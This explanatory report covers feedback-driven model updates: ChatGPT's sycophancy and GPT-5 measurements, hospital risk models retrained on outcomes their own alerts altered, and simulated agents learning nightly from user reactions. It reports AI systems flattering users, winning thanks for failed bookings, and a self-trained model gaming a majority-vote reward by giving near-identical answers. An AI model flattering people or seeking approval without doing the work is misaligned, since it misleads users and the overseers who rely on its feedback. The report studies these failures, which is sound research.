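OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) contains the clearest evidence of change. OpenAI graded GPT-5's answers for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The A/B results matter more than the scores on the fixed set, because GPT-5 had been trained on such grades. But if the same kind of grader produced the A/B figures, they would miss any flattery that the grader doesn't recognise.

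Some users found GPT-5, the safer version, colder and felt that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that this version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also began to let customers choose a personality, such as "friendly" or "candid". The company continued to learn from users' behaviour. GPT-5 launched with a router that picks a model for each request, and OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models, which answers they preferred, and measured correctness.

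Later tests shifted from flattery to its more serious consequences. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health. It describes an October update, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory responses in such conversations by 65–80%. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant with long simulated conversations on these subjects and on self-harm. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the same kind of test, in which every reply has to meet the safety policy. Long conversations are better than single questions at testing for the April failure, because a chatbot that gives in a little at each turn may never produce one plainly bad answer. Astra did better than its predecessor on all three subjects. But the card's chapters on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment have no heading for sycophancy,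 so readers can't follow the GPT-5 measure from one model to the next.

OpenAI has also developed Deployment Simulation, a way to test a model on real conversations before release. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's answer and has the new model write another. Staff then search the new answers for unwanted behaviour and estimate how often it will occur. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a trial with GPT-5.4. Among behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the method had predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. OpenAI could have used such a method to measure the April update's flattery in advance, but only if staff had thought to look for it. Because the method replays single answers, it can't show how a person changes over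 weeks of talking to the new model.

OpenAI's promises about hands-on testing and blocking releases are harder for outsiders to check, because system cards include scores but rarely the arguments that led to a release.

### Complaints and clicks

The April episode also gives developers a reason to listen to users. Users complained as soon as the update came out, and within a weekend their reactions had helped expose a fault that the offline tests, safety tests and A/B test had all missed. OpenAI concluded that its tests will sometimes lag behind what it learns from real use. Meta's researchers say that training without user feedback has its own bias, because paid experts follow written guidelines and may not share ordinary people's priorities.

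The complaints that helped in April differed from thumbs because people described what was wrong, and staff read the descriptions and decided what to do. If they had only clicked thumbs-down, their objections would have been averaged with the approval of users who enjoyed the flattery. OpenAI now uses some feedback in this more careful way. For Astra, it collected conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, then checked whether the new model repeated that error or made any other. The flags determine which questions go into the test, but a pleasing answer gets no credit unless it is also accurate.

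Clicks and complaints can both miss problems that appear later. A user rates an answer seconds after reading it, but the consequences of bad advice may take months to appear. The customer with the imaginary ticket gives a thumbs-up today and learns at the airport that the booking doesn't exist. OpenAI admitted in its first post that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Asking users again a few weeks later would catch the false booking, much as Cursor checks whether code is still there after a fixed interval.

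It would do less for people who have come to depend on the chatbot's approval. In March 2025, a month before the update, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These users were excited, and would presumably have given the chatbot a thumbs-up. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the crises the chatbot caused. But at the time OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of distress, and people who trust a chatbot that completely are unlikely to report it. The company has since begun searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

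## Hospital risk models whose predictions change the data they learn from

A hospital risk model estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate or die, and sends an alert when the estimate passes a threshold. The hospital can check the estimate against what happens to the patient, whereas ChatGPT's thumbs ratings measured what people liked. But clinicians act on the estimates, and their actions change what happens. If an alert leads to treatment that works, the hospital's records will show a patient who had signs of danger but came to no harm. A model later trained on those records will underestimate how dangerous the signs are.

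### When a saved patient looks like a false alarm

Suppose 1,000 patients pass through a ward, and 120 of them would deteriorate without extra help. A model flags 100 of those 120, along with 100 patients who were never in danger. Doctors treat everyone flagged and prevent 40 from deteriorating. Anyone who then checks the model against the records will count 140 false alarms instead of 100, because those 40 patients were flagged but did not deteriorate.

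| Measure | If nobody had acted on the alerts | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: flagged patients who deteriorate | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Sensitivity: deteriorating patients who were flagged | 100 of 120 (83%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Specificity: stable patients who were not flagged | 780 of 880 (89%) | 780 of 920 (85%) |
| Unflagged patients who stay stable | 780 of 800 (97.5%) | 780 of 800 (97.5%) |

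Only the last measure is unaffected, because the doctors received no alerts about those patients. More effective treatment makes the model look worse. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated a model whose true accuracy never changed. When its alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, its recorded sensitivity was off by about 40% and its recorded precision by about 65%.

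Retraining on this misleading measurement makes the model worse. A model trained on the ward's new records learns that patients like the 200 have a 30% risk. If the hospital sends alerts at 40%, these patients no longer trigger one, and the 40 whom treatment would have saved deteriorate. The 30% figure is correct for patients who get an alert, but a doctor deciding whether to intervene needs to know the risk without one. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem for any case in which developers replace a score that already guides treatment. The effect resembles concept drift, but retraining on recent data, the usual remedy for drift, causes the damage here.

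### How much accuracy retraining can cost

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022) is the largest study of this effect, a simulation on the records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues divided the Boston records into ten periods and trained a model to predict death. In each period, they assumed that some of the model's correct alarms had prevented deaths, changed those patients' records to "survived", and retrained the model. They set the alert threshold each time so that the model would catch 90% of deaths.

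When only 5% of correct alarms saved a life, one retraining cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, so 73 of every 100 patients who would survive got a false alarm, up from 56. The model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random patient who dies above a random one who survives) fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance roughly levelled off after two or three retrainings. The published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), gives the relative loss of specificity after one retraining as 9% to 39%, where the 39% is the drop from 0.44 to 0.27.

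Prevented deaths may not explain all of the lost specificity. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 0.60 with no interventions, 0.48 when 5% of correct alarms saved a life and 0.41 when 50% did. Most of the loss therefore appeared at the lowest rate, and raising that rate tenfold added comparatively little. The simulation also relabeled as dead 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly judged safe, to represent neglect by staff who trusted it. A few such deaths among low-scoring patients would mean lowering the threshold a long way to keep catching 90% of deaths. It is unclear from the description whether the comparison model's data also included neglect. If it didn't, neglect could account for much of the loss.

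The damage can also spread to other models, whose developers might never have heard of the first one. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that predicts acute kidney injury, then used the resulting records to train a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. Preventing half of the injuries that the first model correctly predicted removed 185 of those deaths from the records, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

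In a third simulation, the two models ran side by side. Treating a patient because of one model's prediction changes the blood results the other model used, so the other prediction may no longer apply. Acting on 10% of the alarms invalidated 259 predictions, while acting on 75% invalidated 12,803. The share of predictions that were both valid and correct then fell from 45% to 33% for kidney injury and from 49% to 35% for death. This problem is easier to solve than the others because the hospital can rerun the models after each change in treatment. Vaid and colleagues recommend doing so, though Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* warns that collecting fresh data can be costly or impractical.

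These simulations don't show how often alerts save patients in practice. Researchers at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto tried to find out for CHARTwatch, a model that has warned of deterioration in patients on the hospital's medical wards since October 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) followed 100 consecutive alerts with surveys and chart reviews. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. The results best matched a simulation in which about 10% of correct alerts prevent the outcome.

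Colacci and colleagues then simulated retraining at rates like this and estimated that each round would reduce the AUC by less than 2%. This is much milder than the result from Vaid and colleagues, and it is based on observations of how one hospital's staff respond. But 100 alerts are too few to estimate a rate of 10% very precisely, and the losses accumulate with each retraining.

### When a false alarm comes true

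A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. If a model wrongly predicts that a very ill patient will die, doctors who trust it may switch from treatment to palliative care. If the patient then dies, the records show the prediction as correct. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with data from about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, roughly 10% of which ended in death. They trained models on the earliest years and updated them every year until 2019.

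With accurate labels, a model updated yearly did much better than one that never changed. When every false alarm was recorded as a death, the unchanged model did better because so many of the labels were wrong. In one setting, the model initially flagged 20% of survivors. Among 1,000 patients, that is 180 of the 900 who would have lived. If every prediction were trusted for a year, those 180 would be recorded as deaths, in addition to the 100 real ones.

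The AUC, the usual measure of accuracy, may not reveal this problem. In one experiment with 50 updates, it stayed level while the false alarm rate kept climbing. The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. The updates raised everyone's estimated risk but left the ranking much the same, so more healthy patients passed the threshold. The researchers chose a new threshold after every update to hold false alarms at 20%, but this failed because they had to use the corrupted records to choose it.

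In a second study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) examined what makes the errors grow. When the initial false alarm rate was 20%, larger neural networks got worse faster because they fit the wrong labels better, but at 10% network size made no clear difference. A common way of choosing the threshold, which balances precision against sensitivity, gave a false alarm rate of 19%. A stricter threshold with a rate of 9% looked slightly worse at first but led to a better model within a few years.

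Frequent updates did little extra harm if each one also used all the older data. They did more harm when the model trained only on a recent window. Suppose that a hospital has 3,000 accurate old records and adds 1,000 a year, 180 of them wrong. If it keeps everything, 4.5% of the labels are wrong at the first update and 12% at the sixth. If it trains only on the latest year, 18% are wrong every time. (The real numbers would grow faster, since each worse model produces more false alarms.)

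Both studies describe a worst case in which doctors follow every false alarm and every patient with a false alarm dies. But the clinicians in Toronto disagreed with a third of the alerts, and most hospital alerts call for more care, not less. The model deteriorates much more slowly when doctors don't fully trust it. In the 2022 study, having people overrule a random half of the false alarms protected the model better than halving the false alarm rate with a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold removes only borderline cases, while people can also correct the model's more confident mistakes.

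### The risk of leaving a model alone

Hospitals can't avoid these problems by never updating their models. During the first wave of COVID-19, changes in patients and their care altered the pattern of sepsis alerts so much that one hospital temporarily switched them off, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Slower changes can also cause problems. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that finds side effects of cancer treatment in doctors' notes. Its developers tuned it on several hundred older notes, and it did worse on live notes written years later with different templates. Its accuracy fell more in grading the severity of side effects than in identifying their causes.

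Models often get worse over time, but not always. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields, 91% of which got worse, but warns against reading this as the share of medical tools that will fail. Some apparent declines may come from changes in how the labels are recorded. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* used past records from several hospitals to test how unchanged models would have performed over time. The risk estimates for delirium and sepsis drifted away from the recorded rates. The researchers suspect that changing coding habits were the cause, because those labels came from the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign at discharge. Labels for kidney injury came from laboratory values, which are less likely to shift. Retraining the sepsis model in response might only teach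 it the new coding habits.

The two risks call for opposite precautions. Earlier research found that models adapted fastest to the Boston hospital's 2008 change of record system when they were trained only on the past year's data. Adam and colleagues found in 2020 that this method was one of the worst when predictions had altered the labels. A hospital therefore needs to know why its model is getting worse before choosing a remedy.

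### Radiologists' corrections in Oslo

The risk is smaller for models that identify a condition the patient already has. As Vaid and colleagues point out, treatment can prevent a future death but can't change whether a scan showed bleeding. Radiology is therefore a promising place to learn from clinicians. *Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (Liu, Nesvold and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team in Oslo tried this with a model for detecting bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. The team ran VIOLA-AI for three months in the summer of 2024 on 2,167 patients with suspected head injury or stroke. Its results appeared in the hospital's image system within about three minutes, marked as not approved for clinical use. Radiologists corrected its mistakes by redrawing the outline of the bleed, and the team added 40 corrected scans to the training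 data.

| Test | Measure | Before the 40 scans | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans from the three months | Sensitivity | 83.1% | 90.3% |
| Scans from the three months | Specificity | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| Held-out test | Sensitivity | 98.6% | 100% |
| Held-out test | Specificity | 94.0% | 90.0% |

Accuracy on the hospital's own patients apparently rose, but the evidence is weak. The first test contained 154 bleeds, and the updated model found about 11 more of them than the original model did. The 40 corrected scans came from the same period as the test, and the paper doesn't state that the team excluded them from it. If the test included those scans, they could account for all 11 of the additional bleeds found.

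The held-out test avoids this problem, but the model had already found 69 of its 70 bleeds, so it had almost no room to improve. False alarms rose from 9 to 15 among the 150 scans without bleeding, so specificity fell. In the other test, which used the same 150 scans, specificity rose slightly, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The paper also reports a larger gain in sensitivity, from 79.2% to 90.3%, but this includes an earlier update that used public data and scans from outside the project, so it doesn't measure the effect of the radiologists' corrections alone.

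Other hospitals collect simpler feedback. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, radiologists clicked to agree or disagree with the model's reading, and the project forwarded their answers to the developer. Clicking is quicker than redrawing an outline, but it does not show the developer where the mistake was. The project retested the model's diagnostic accuracy whenever the developer changed its architecture.

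### Patients who lose their place after an update

Clinicians also influence what data a model has about each patient, because they decide whom to test. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) simulated an update that added laboratory results to a model for emergency departments. Three hours after patients arrived, the model predicted which of them the hospital would admit. Staff would then look first at the 20% with the highest scores.

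The update caught more of the admitted patients overall. But among those without laboratory results, it caught only 4.2%, while a model retrained on the old kinds of data caught 18.8%. At a second hospital, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%. Doctors order tests for patients who worry them, so patients with results tended to be sicker and moved up the list, pushing untested patients off it. If staff also use the list to decide whom to test next, a seriously ill patient who drops off it may stay untested.

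To fix this, Siddappa and colleagues set separate alert thresholds for patients with and without test results, which kept the untested patients' share of alerts unchanged. This recovered most or all of the loss and made the overall result almost no worse. But a hospital has to know that the problem exists, and it can't tell from the model's average accuracy. Clinicians are unlikely to notice either. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for the wider problem that people who use a model can't tell how or why an update has changed its behaviour.

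### Getting better labels, and what it costs

Vaid and colleagues mainly recommend recording which predictions clinicians followed. Most hospital software doesn't do this, and they note that a hospital would have to stop using its models until its software did. The records also don't correct the labels by themselves. When new models in the simulations were given data on which patients had received an intervention, they relied too heavily on it and did worse on new patients. Ansari and colleagues add that doctors treat the patients they consider most at risk, so a model can learn to associate treatment itself with higher risk.

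Another option is to drop every patient whom the old model flagged. In both studies by Adam and colleagues, this was the most effective remedy they tested. On the ward with 1,000 patients, it would remove 200 people. Only 20 of the remaining 800 deteriorated, and the old model had missed all of them, so the hospital would need its older records to train the new model on typical cases.

Colacci and colleagues instead dropped only the flagged patients who had stayed well, and found that this might help. On the same ward, this would remove the 40 saved patients but also the 100 false alarms. The only flagged patients left in the data would be those who deteriorated, so the new model would tend to overestimate risk. If the hospital had recorded which alerts clinicians acted on, it could at least keep the false alarms that nobody acted on.

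**Withholding some predictions.** Hiding the model's output for a random share of patients is the most direct way to learn what happens without an alert. Their outcomes give accurate labels for both testing and retraining, but those patients may miss alerts that would have helped them. If about half of a model's alerts are right, measuring its precision to within ten percentage points takes roughly 100 withheld alerts. On the example ward, 50 of those patients would deteriorate, and an alert would have saved 20 of them. By comparison, a user loses a second or two when Cursor's Tab tries out a doubtful suggestion. Ansari and colleagues consider withholding hard to justify once a model has become part of normal care. It is easier to defend before then, while nobody knows whether the alerts help.

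**Independent labels.** A hospital can use labels that the model's advice is less likely to change. Laboratory criteria avoid changes in coding habits, but treatment prompted by the model still affects them, because a treated patient's blood results improve too. Expert judgment can help if the expert hasn't seen the prediction. In 2022, Adam and colleagues suggested asking clinicians for their opinion of a random sample of patients both before and after they see the model's output. The difference would measure the model's influence, and developers could leave out cases where the prediction seemed unreliable. Asking only afterwards would be easier, but the prediction may already have swayed the clinicians, a risk that also applied to the radiologists in Oslo who corrected VIOLA-AI's outlines.

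Instead of retraining the whole model, developers can recalibrate it, which means adjusting only how its scores translate into probabilities. For example, if a model's 20% estimates come true 10% of the time, developers can halve them. Recalibration usually preserves the ranking of patients and is easy to reverse, which limits the harm bad data can do. But it still depends on the recorded outcomes. Recalibrating the ward's model would lower its estimate for flagged patients from 50% to 30%, exactly as retraining did. Vaid and colleagues recalibrated after every retraining and still saw large losses.

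**Estimating what would have happened.** Ansari and colleagues propose correcting the measurements with an estimate of how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented. For precision, the formula is

corrected precision = P(D | A) − CE / P(A).

P(D | A) is the recorded share of flagged patients who deteriorate, P(A) is the share of all patients flagged, and CE is the change the model caused in the overall deterioration rate. On the ward, the alerts reduced deterioration from 12% to 8%, so CE is −0.04. The corrected precision is 0.30 + 0.04/0.20 = 0.50, which matches the true figure.

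In simulations, the method's estimates were close to the true accuracy. In a real hospital, researchers don't know CE and have to estimate it from how well the treatment works and how many more patients receive it. No test can confirm that they have accounted for every difference between treated and untreated patients. The method corrects the measured accuracy but leaves the training labels unchanged. Its main use would be to stop a hospital from retraining or abandoning a model that only appears to have got worse.

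### What regulators require

Rules for medical software have to allow useful updates without letting an approved model turn into an untested one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a predetermined change control plan. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, explains that developers who describe the planned changes and the method for making them in advance can avoid a new application for each update. The checklist recommends setting the level of decline in performance that will trigger an update, finding the cause before choosing a remedy, and repeating every test done before the first release.

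The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning do not require a new assessment if the provider planned them in advance and the original assessment covered them. Article 15 requires developers of such systems to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain.

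Planning the changes in advance is not enough if the test uses the wrong labels. Suppose a plan allows retraining whenever precision drops below 40%, and accepts the new model if it does better than the old one on the latest records. The ward's model, with a true precision of 50%, would trigger retraining because its alerts had saved 40 people. The replacement could then pass the test by predicting that those people were never in danger. A shadow release would not expose this fault either, because clinicians can't act on predictions they don't see. To prevent it, the plan would have to specify how the hospital will obtain outcomes that the model has not changed, or how it will correct for those it has.

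## A simulated year of learning every night from users

Most of the evidence has covered only a few updates. Cursor has made far more but has not published accuracy scores for a long series of them. *Learning through Discernment*, a November 2026 study by Sirisilp Kongsilp, tested many successive updates in simulation. Small language models worked for simulated users each day, trained on some of their own attempts each night, and were regularly tested on the same held-out test. Kongsilp ran this process 127 times, for up to 365 simulated days, to find which judge should choose the attempts a model learns from.

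### A day's work and a night's training

The main tests used the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights. A model of this size can run on a phone or laptop, so the user's reactions would never have to leave the device. Its workplace was WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1,000 products. Each cycle had five steps:

1. The model works through 30 shopping requests. For each one it searches, opens product pages and buys something, or runs out of time after 15 steps.
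2. A simulated user, who knows whether the purchase was right, reacts to each attempt.
3. The judge accepts some of the attempts as lessons.
4. Overnight, training adjusts an adapter so that the model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in those attempts. Recent lessons from earlier nights are mixed in to limit forgetting.
5. In the morning, the updated model takes a held-out test of 50 requests. (In the longest runs, the later tests were less frequent.)

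The shop scores a purchase from 0 to 1 by how well its type, features, options and price match the request. Buying nothing scores 0. The test score is the average of these scores, multiplied by 100.

The first experiment compared four judges with no learning at all, in five runs of 14 days each.

| Judge | How it decides | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Accepts purchases that the shop scores at 0.5 or more | 63.2 |
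| Stated verdict | Accepts attempts that the user clearly praised | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Reviews its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| The model, hearing the user | Also reads the user's reaction | 23.1 |
| None | The model never learns | 14.2 |

The true outcome is rarely available to a deployed system, so the first row is an upper limit. When the judge used the true outcome, scores rose from about 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. The stated verdict is also idealized, because a fixed rule receives the kind of reaction the simulated user chose and can't misread it. But this user praised only perfect purchases, so each run had at most seven lessons in two weeks. Three of the five runs still reached 54 to 61, while the other two stayed below 20.

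A handful of lessons could have such a large effect because the model only had to learn to finish the purchase. Before any training, it bought something on 19% of the test requests, and those purchases averaged 67 points, for an overall score of about 13. After two weeks of training scored by the true outcome, it bought something on 99% of requests, at an average of 63 points, for an overall score of about 62. The whole gain came from pressing the "Buy Now" button, and the model became no better at choosing products. These results may not carry over to subtler skills, which are probably slower to learn and perhaps slower to lose.

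### When the model judged its own work

The runs in which the model judged itself began almost as well. After a week they averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them. By day 14, all nine runs that finished scored lower than they had on day 7, and one scored 0.

Kongsilp let five new runs continue for a year to see whether the decline would pass, with the model judging itself and hearing the user. They peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, had fallen back to 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5, with three of the five at 0. A single run judged by the true outcome had climbed to 64 after two weeks, and in the remaining months it never scored below 55 or above 64. One run is weak evidence of stability, but the shorter runs with the same judge barely differed from one another. The practice requests ran out after about 227 days, so the last months repeated old ones.

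Changing the adapter didn't prevent the decline. Kongsilp tried lowering the learning rate every four days, and also tried freezing the adapter every two days and adding a new one. All the designs scored between 46 and 53 on day 7 and between 26 and 38 on day 14.

The most likely cause is that the model accepted too many of its own failures, which made up 17% to 47% of the lessons in these runs. But the runs with more failures among their lessons did not reliably end lower than the other self-judged runs. The comparison with the true-outcome runs also isn't entirely fair, because those runs had no retries. In runs with any other judge, the model retried rejected attempts with a hint, and training then taught it to prefer a successful retry to the original attempt. Some of the decline could come from this extra training, and Kongsilp did not test the two possible causes separately.

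Larger models can decline in the same way. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a model with seven billion weights on mathematics problems without giving it the answers. The model answered each problem 32 times, and each answer that matched the most common one earned a reward. At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers. On one of the three training sets, accuracy collapsed after 400 to 600 steps, while training on true answers kept improving the model. The collapsed model wrote near-random text and then gave almost the same final answer whatever the question, which earned the full reward because all 32 answers agreed.

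Training on true outcomes does not guarantee stability, however. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a model of the same size to write programs, rewarding it only for whether each program passed its tests. In one long run, the model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell close to zero by step 200. Lin used a plain policy gradient, whereas in Kongsilp's true-outcome runs the model imitated successful attempts for at most 40 steps a night. Either difference might explain why Kongsilp's model remained stable, but neither study isolates the reason.

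Lin also found a partial remedy, which was to train in short sessions, start each new session from the best version of the last, and stop it soon after its expected peak. This gave a final success rate of 22.2%, compared with 11.8% for plain training, though only three runs used this method. Kongsilp used the held-out test only to measure performance, and each day began with the adapter trained the night before, whatever its score. If the model had returned to the previous day's adapter after a bad score, the self-judged runs might have stayed near their peak. A developer could supply a phone with a fixed set of test tasks for this purpose.

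### Polite thanks for a failed search

Instead of judging itself, the shopping model could be judged by a separate reader, a second copy of the small Qwen3 model that was trained separately. The reader saw the user's request, what the user did next and what the user wrote, but not the attempt or its result. It labeled each reaction positive, negative or unclear, and the shopping model learned nothing from the unclear ones. The reader stayed frozen during each run, so the shopping model could not change the standard it had to meet. A model can still learn to get thanks from people it has failed, as the assistant in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment did.

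Kongsilp built three versions of the reader. The first learned from labelled reactions in ordinary chats. When the user reacted plainly to each outcome, four of its five runs scored between 34 and 59 on day 14. The fifth had received no lessons and scored 6.

In the next experiment, Google's Gemini 3 Flash simulated a more realistic user, writing reactions in the style of a randomly chosen personality, such as terse, picky or polite. When the model bought nothing, this user gave up about half the time, often with thanks. Version 2 of the reader had learned from a much larger model's labels on a wider range of conversations, but it often scored such thanks as approval. In one case, a shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper replied, "thank you so much for trying to help me", and left. The reader gave this the top score with 92% confidence.

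Two of the five runs with version 2 reached 55 and 57. The other three each learned from between one and three polite farewells on the first night, and scored between 0 and 3 from the next morning on. They could not recover, because a model that never buys anything has no successes to learn from and keeps meeting users who give up politely. At least 96% of what these three runs learned from was failures. Waiting for five new lessons before training, and giving long attempts no more weight than short ones, reduced the number of ruined runs from three to two.

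A larger model reading the reactions might also have made this mistake. The 32-billion-weight model that supplied the labels had also written some of the difficult examples. When it labelled them for version 3, under revised instructions, it still mistook about half of its own politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions for approval.

Version 3 first decides whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, which excludes thanks for the effort, hedging, sarcasm and silence. If so, it then decides whether the verdict is good or bad. On recorded reactions from the previous experiment, version 2 mistook 15.8% of farewells and polite complaints for success, while version 3 mistook 1.0%. However, version 3 recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%. The comparison favours version 3, because Kongsilp built it after seeing version 2 fail, and its labelling instructions include an example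 almost identical to the loafers message.

In new runs, version 3 kept four of five models at 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 of the true-outcome runs. The fifth dropped to 0 after learning from a single farewell that the reader misread on the first night. Even a 1% error rate makes such an accident fairly likely. A model that buys something on 19% of requests buys nothing on about 24 of its first 30, and the user gives up and says farewell after roughly 12 of those. That makes about 60 farewells on the first night across five runs, of which a reader with a 1% error rate would misread 0.6 on average.

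### Did the failed lessons cause the collapses?

Across 97 of the 14-day shopping runs, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to end with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a run with a larger share of failures always ended lower. This is weaker evidence that bad lessons ruin a model than the size of the correlation suggests, because a collapse also raises the share of failures. Once a model has stopped buying, every attempt fails, so any lesson it receives must come from a failed attempt.

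The correlation also depends heavily on differences between judges. All 25 true-outcome runs had no failed lessons and ended at 60 or above. Without them, the correlation weakens to −0.61. Within the self-judged runs, there was little connection.

The first night gives a better test, because all the models start at about the same level and no collapse has yet happened. Of the 20 runs with a reader, seven learned from at least one failed attempt that night, and six of these ended at 0 to 3. None of the other 13 ended that low. The worst was the run that never received a lesson, and the rest all reached at least 28. If first-night failures had nothing to do with collapse, the chance that all six ruined runs would be among those seven is

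C(7, 6) / C(20, 6) = 7 / 38,760,

or about 1 in 5,500. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n.

The timing supports the same conclusion, since the three runs in the loafers experiment had collapsed by the next morning, before the reader could make further mistakes. A first night also had no more than six lessons, so one failure could make up most of the training. Something else may also have differed between the runs, since five of the six ruined ones used version 2. Planting a failed attempt in the first night's lessons of randomly chosen runs would settle this, and a night's training on the shopping task took only a few minutes.

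### Clean lessons that were too few

Kongsilp extended the version 3 runs to 60 days. The four successful runs declined steadily, to 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60, which was no better than self-judging. The true-outcome runs were still at about 62. Failed attempts made up only 2% to 10% of what the four runs had learned, so learning from failures doesn't obviously explain their decline.

The four runs had few lessons to learn from. Version 3 accepted about two a day, compared with 20 or 21 when the true outcome was used instead, and it passed over nearly nine in ten of the model's good attempts because the user had not clearly approved. Kongsilp doubts that scarcity alone caused the decline, since the runs with version 1 had even fewer lessons and kept their gains. But the version 1 runs lasted only 14 days, and the version 3 runs were also still doing well on day 14.

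Reusing old lessons each night may have worsened the effects of scarcity. Training drew on the 150 most recent steps, or 40 to 50 shopping attempts. At 20 lessons a day, an attempt drops out after two or three nights. At two a day, the model trains on the same attempt for three weeks or more, even though its behaviour has since changed. Cursor's engineers avoid old data partly because repeated training on it can make a habit too strong. These runs also included retries, so the training on preferences may also have caused the fade. Kongsilp proposes limiting a true-outcome run to two lessons a day, which would show whether scarcity is enough to cause it.

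### Customers who could not see the result

The last experiment used τ²-bench, a test in which a customer-service agent changes bookings, orders and phone plans, and the final state of a database determines success. Gemini 3 Flash again played the customer, this time with instructions that Kongsilp had not written. The customer could see the conversation but not the database, so it did not always know whether the agent had succeeded, whereas WebShop's user always knew whether a purchase was right.

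Each model served 30 airline and retail customers a day for 30 days and took a held-out test every third day. The test also included telecom tasks, which the models never practised. Each combination of model and judge had three runs. The table gives the share of test tasks completed on the first and last days.

| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Lessons that were real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
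| 1.7 billion weights, true outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% | 100% |
| 1.7 billion weights, version 3 reader | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% | 20% |
| 0.6 billion weights, true outcome | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% | 100% |
| 0.6 billion weights, version 3 reader | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% | 20% |

Changes of less than about ten points could be noise. The clearest result is the larger model's airline score, which fell to 2% with the reader and ended at 35% in all three true-outcome runs.

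When the reader was the judge, 80% of the lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights. The agent did not complete the task, but the customer replied "C'est parfait" and thanked it. The reader scored this as full approval with 99% confidence. It had understood the customer correctly, but the customer wrongly believed the task was done.

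Improving the reader can't fix this. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows mathematically that if two outcomes look the same to the person giving feedback, that person's choices can't distinguish them, and training that ignores this gives both the same reward. For example, a customer who sees only what the agent reports can't tell whether a flight was actually cancelled.

The smaller model did not collapse. Kongsilp attributes this to how little it learned, but it took in almost as many lessons a day as the larger model (2.4 compared with 2.6), and the same share of its lessons were failures. Something else, or chance, must have prevented a collapse.

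Simulated customers may exaggerate the danger by being too polite. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in an earlier version of this benchmark and compared them with 31 simulators. GPT-4o used polite words such as "please" or "thanks" in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. People were also blunter when the agent made a mistake. Real customers would therefore thank the agent for fewer failures, and probably give fewer clear approvals too.

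But people couldn't reliably tell whether a conversation had succeeded either. They judged that 70.6% of the conversations the benchmark scored as failures were successful. Some of those judgments were probably right, because later audits found errors in the benchmark's tasks and scoring.

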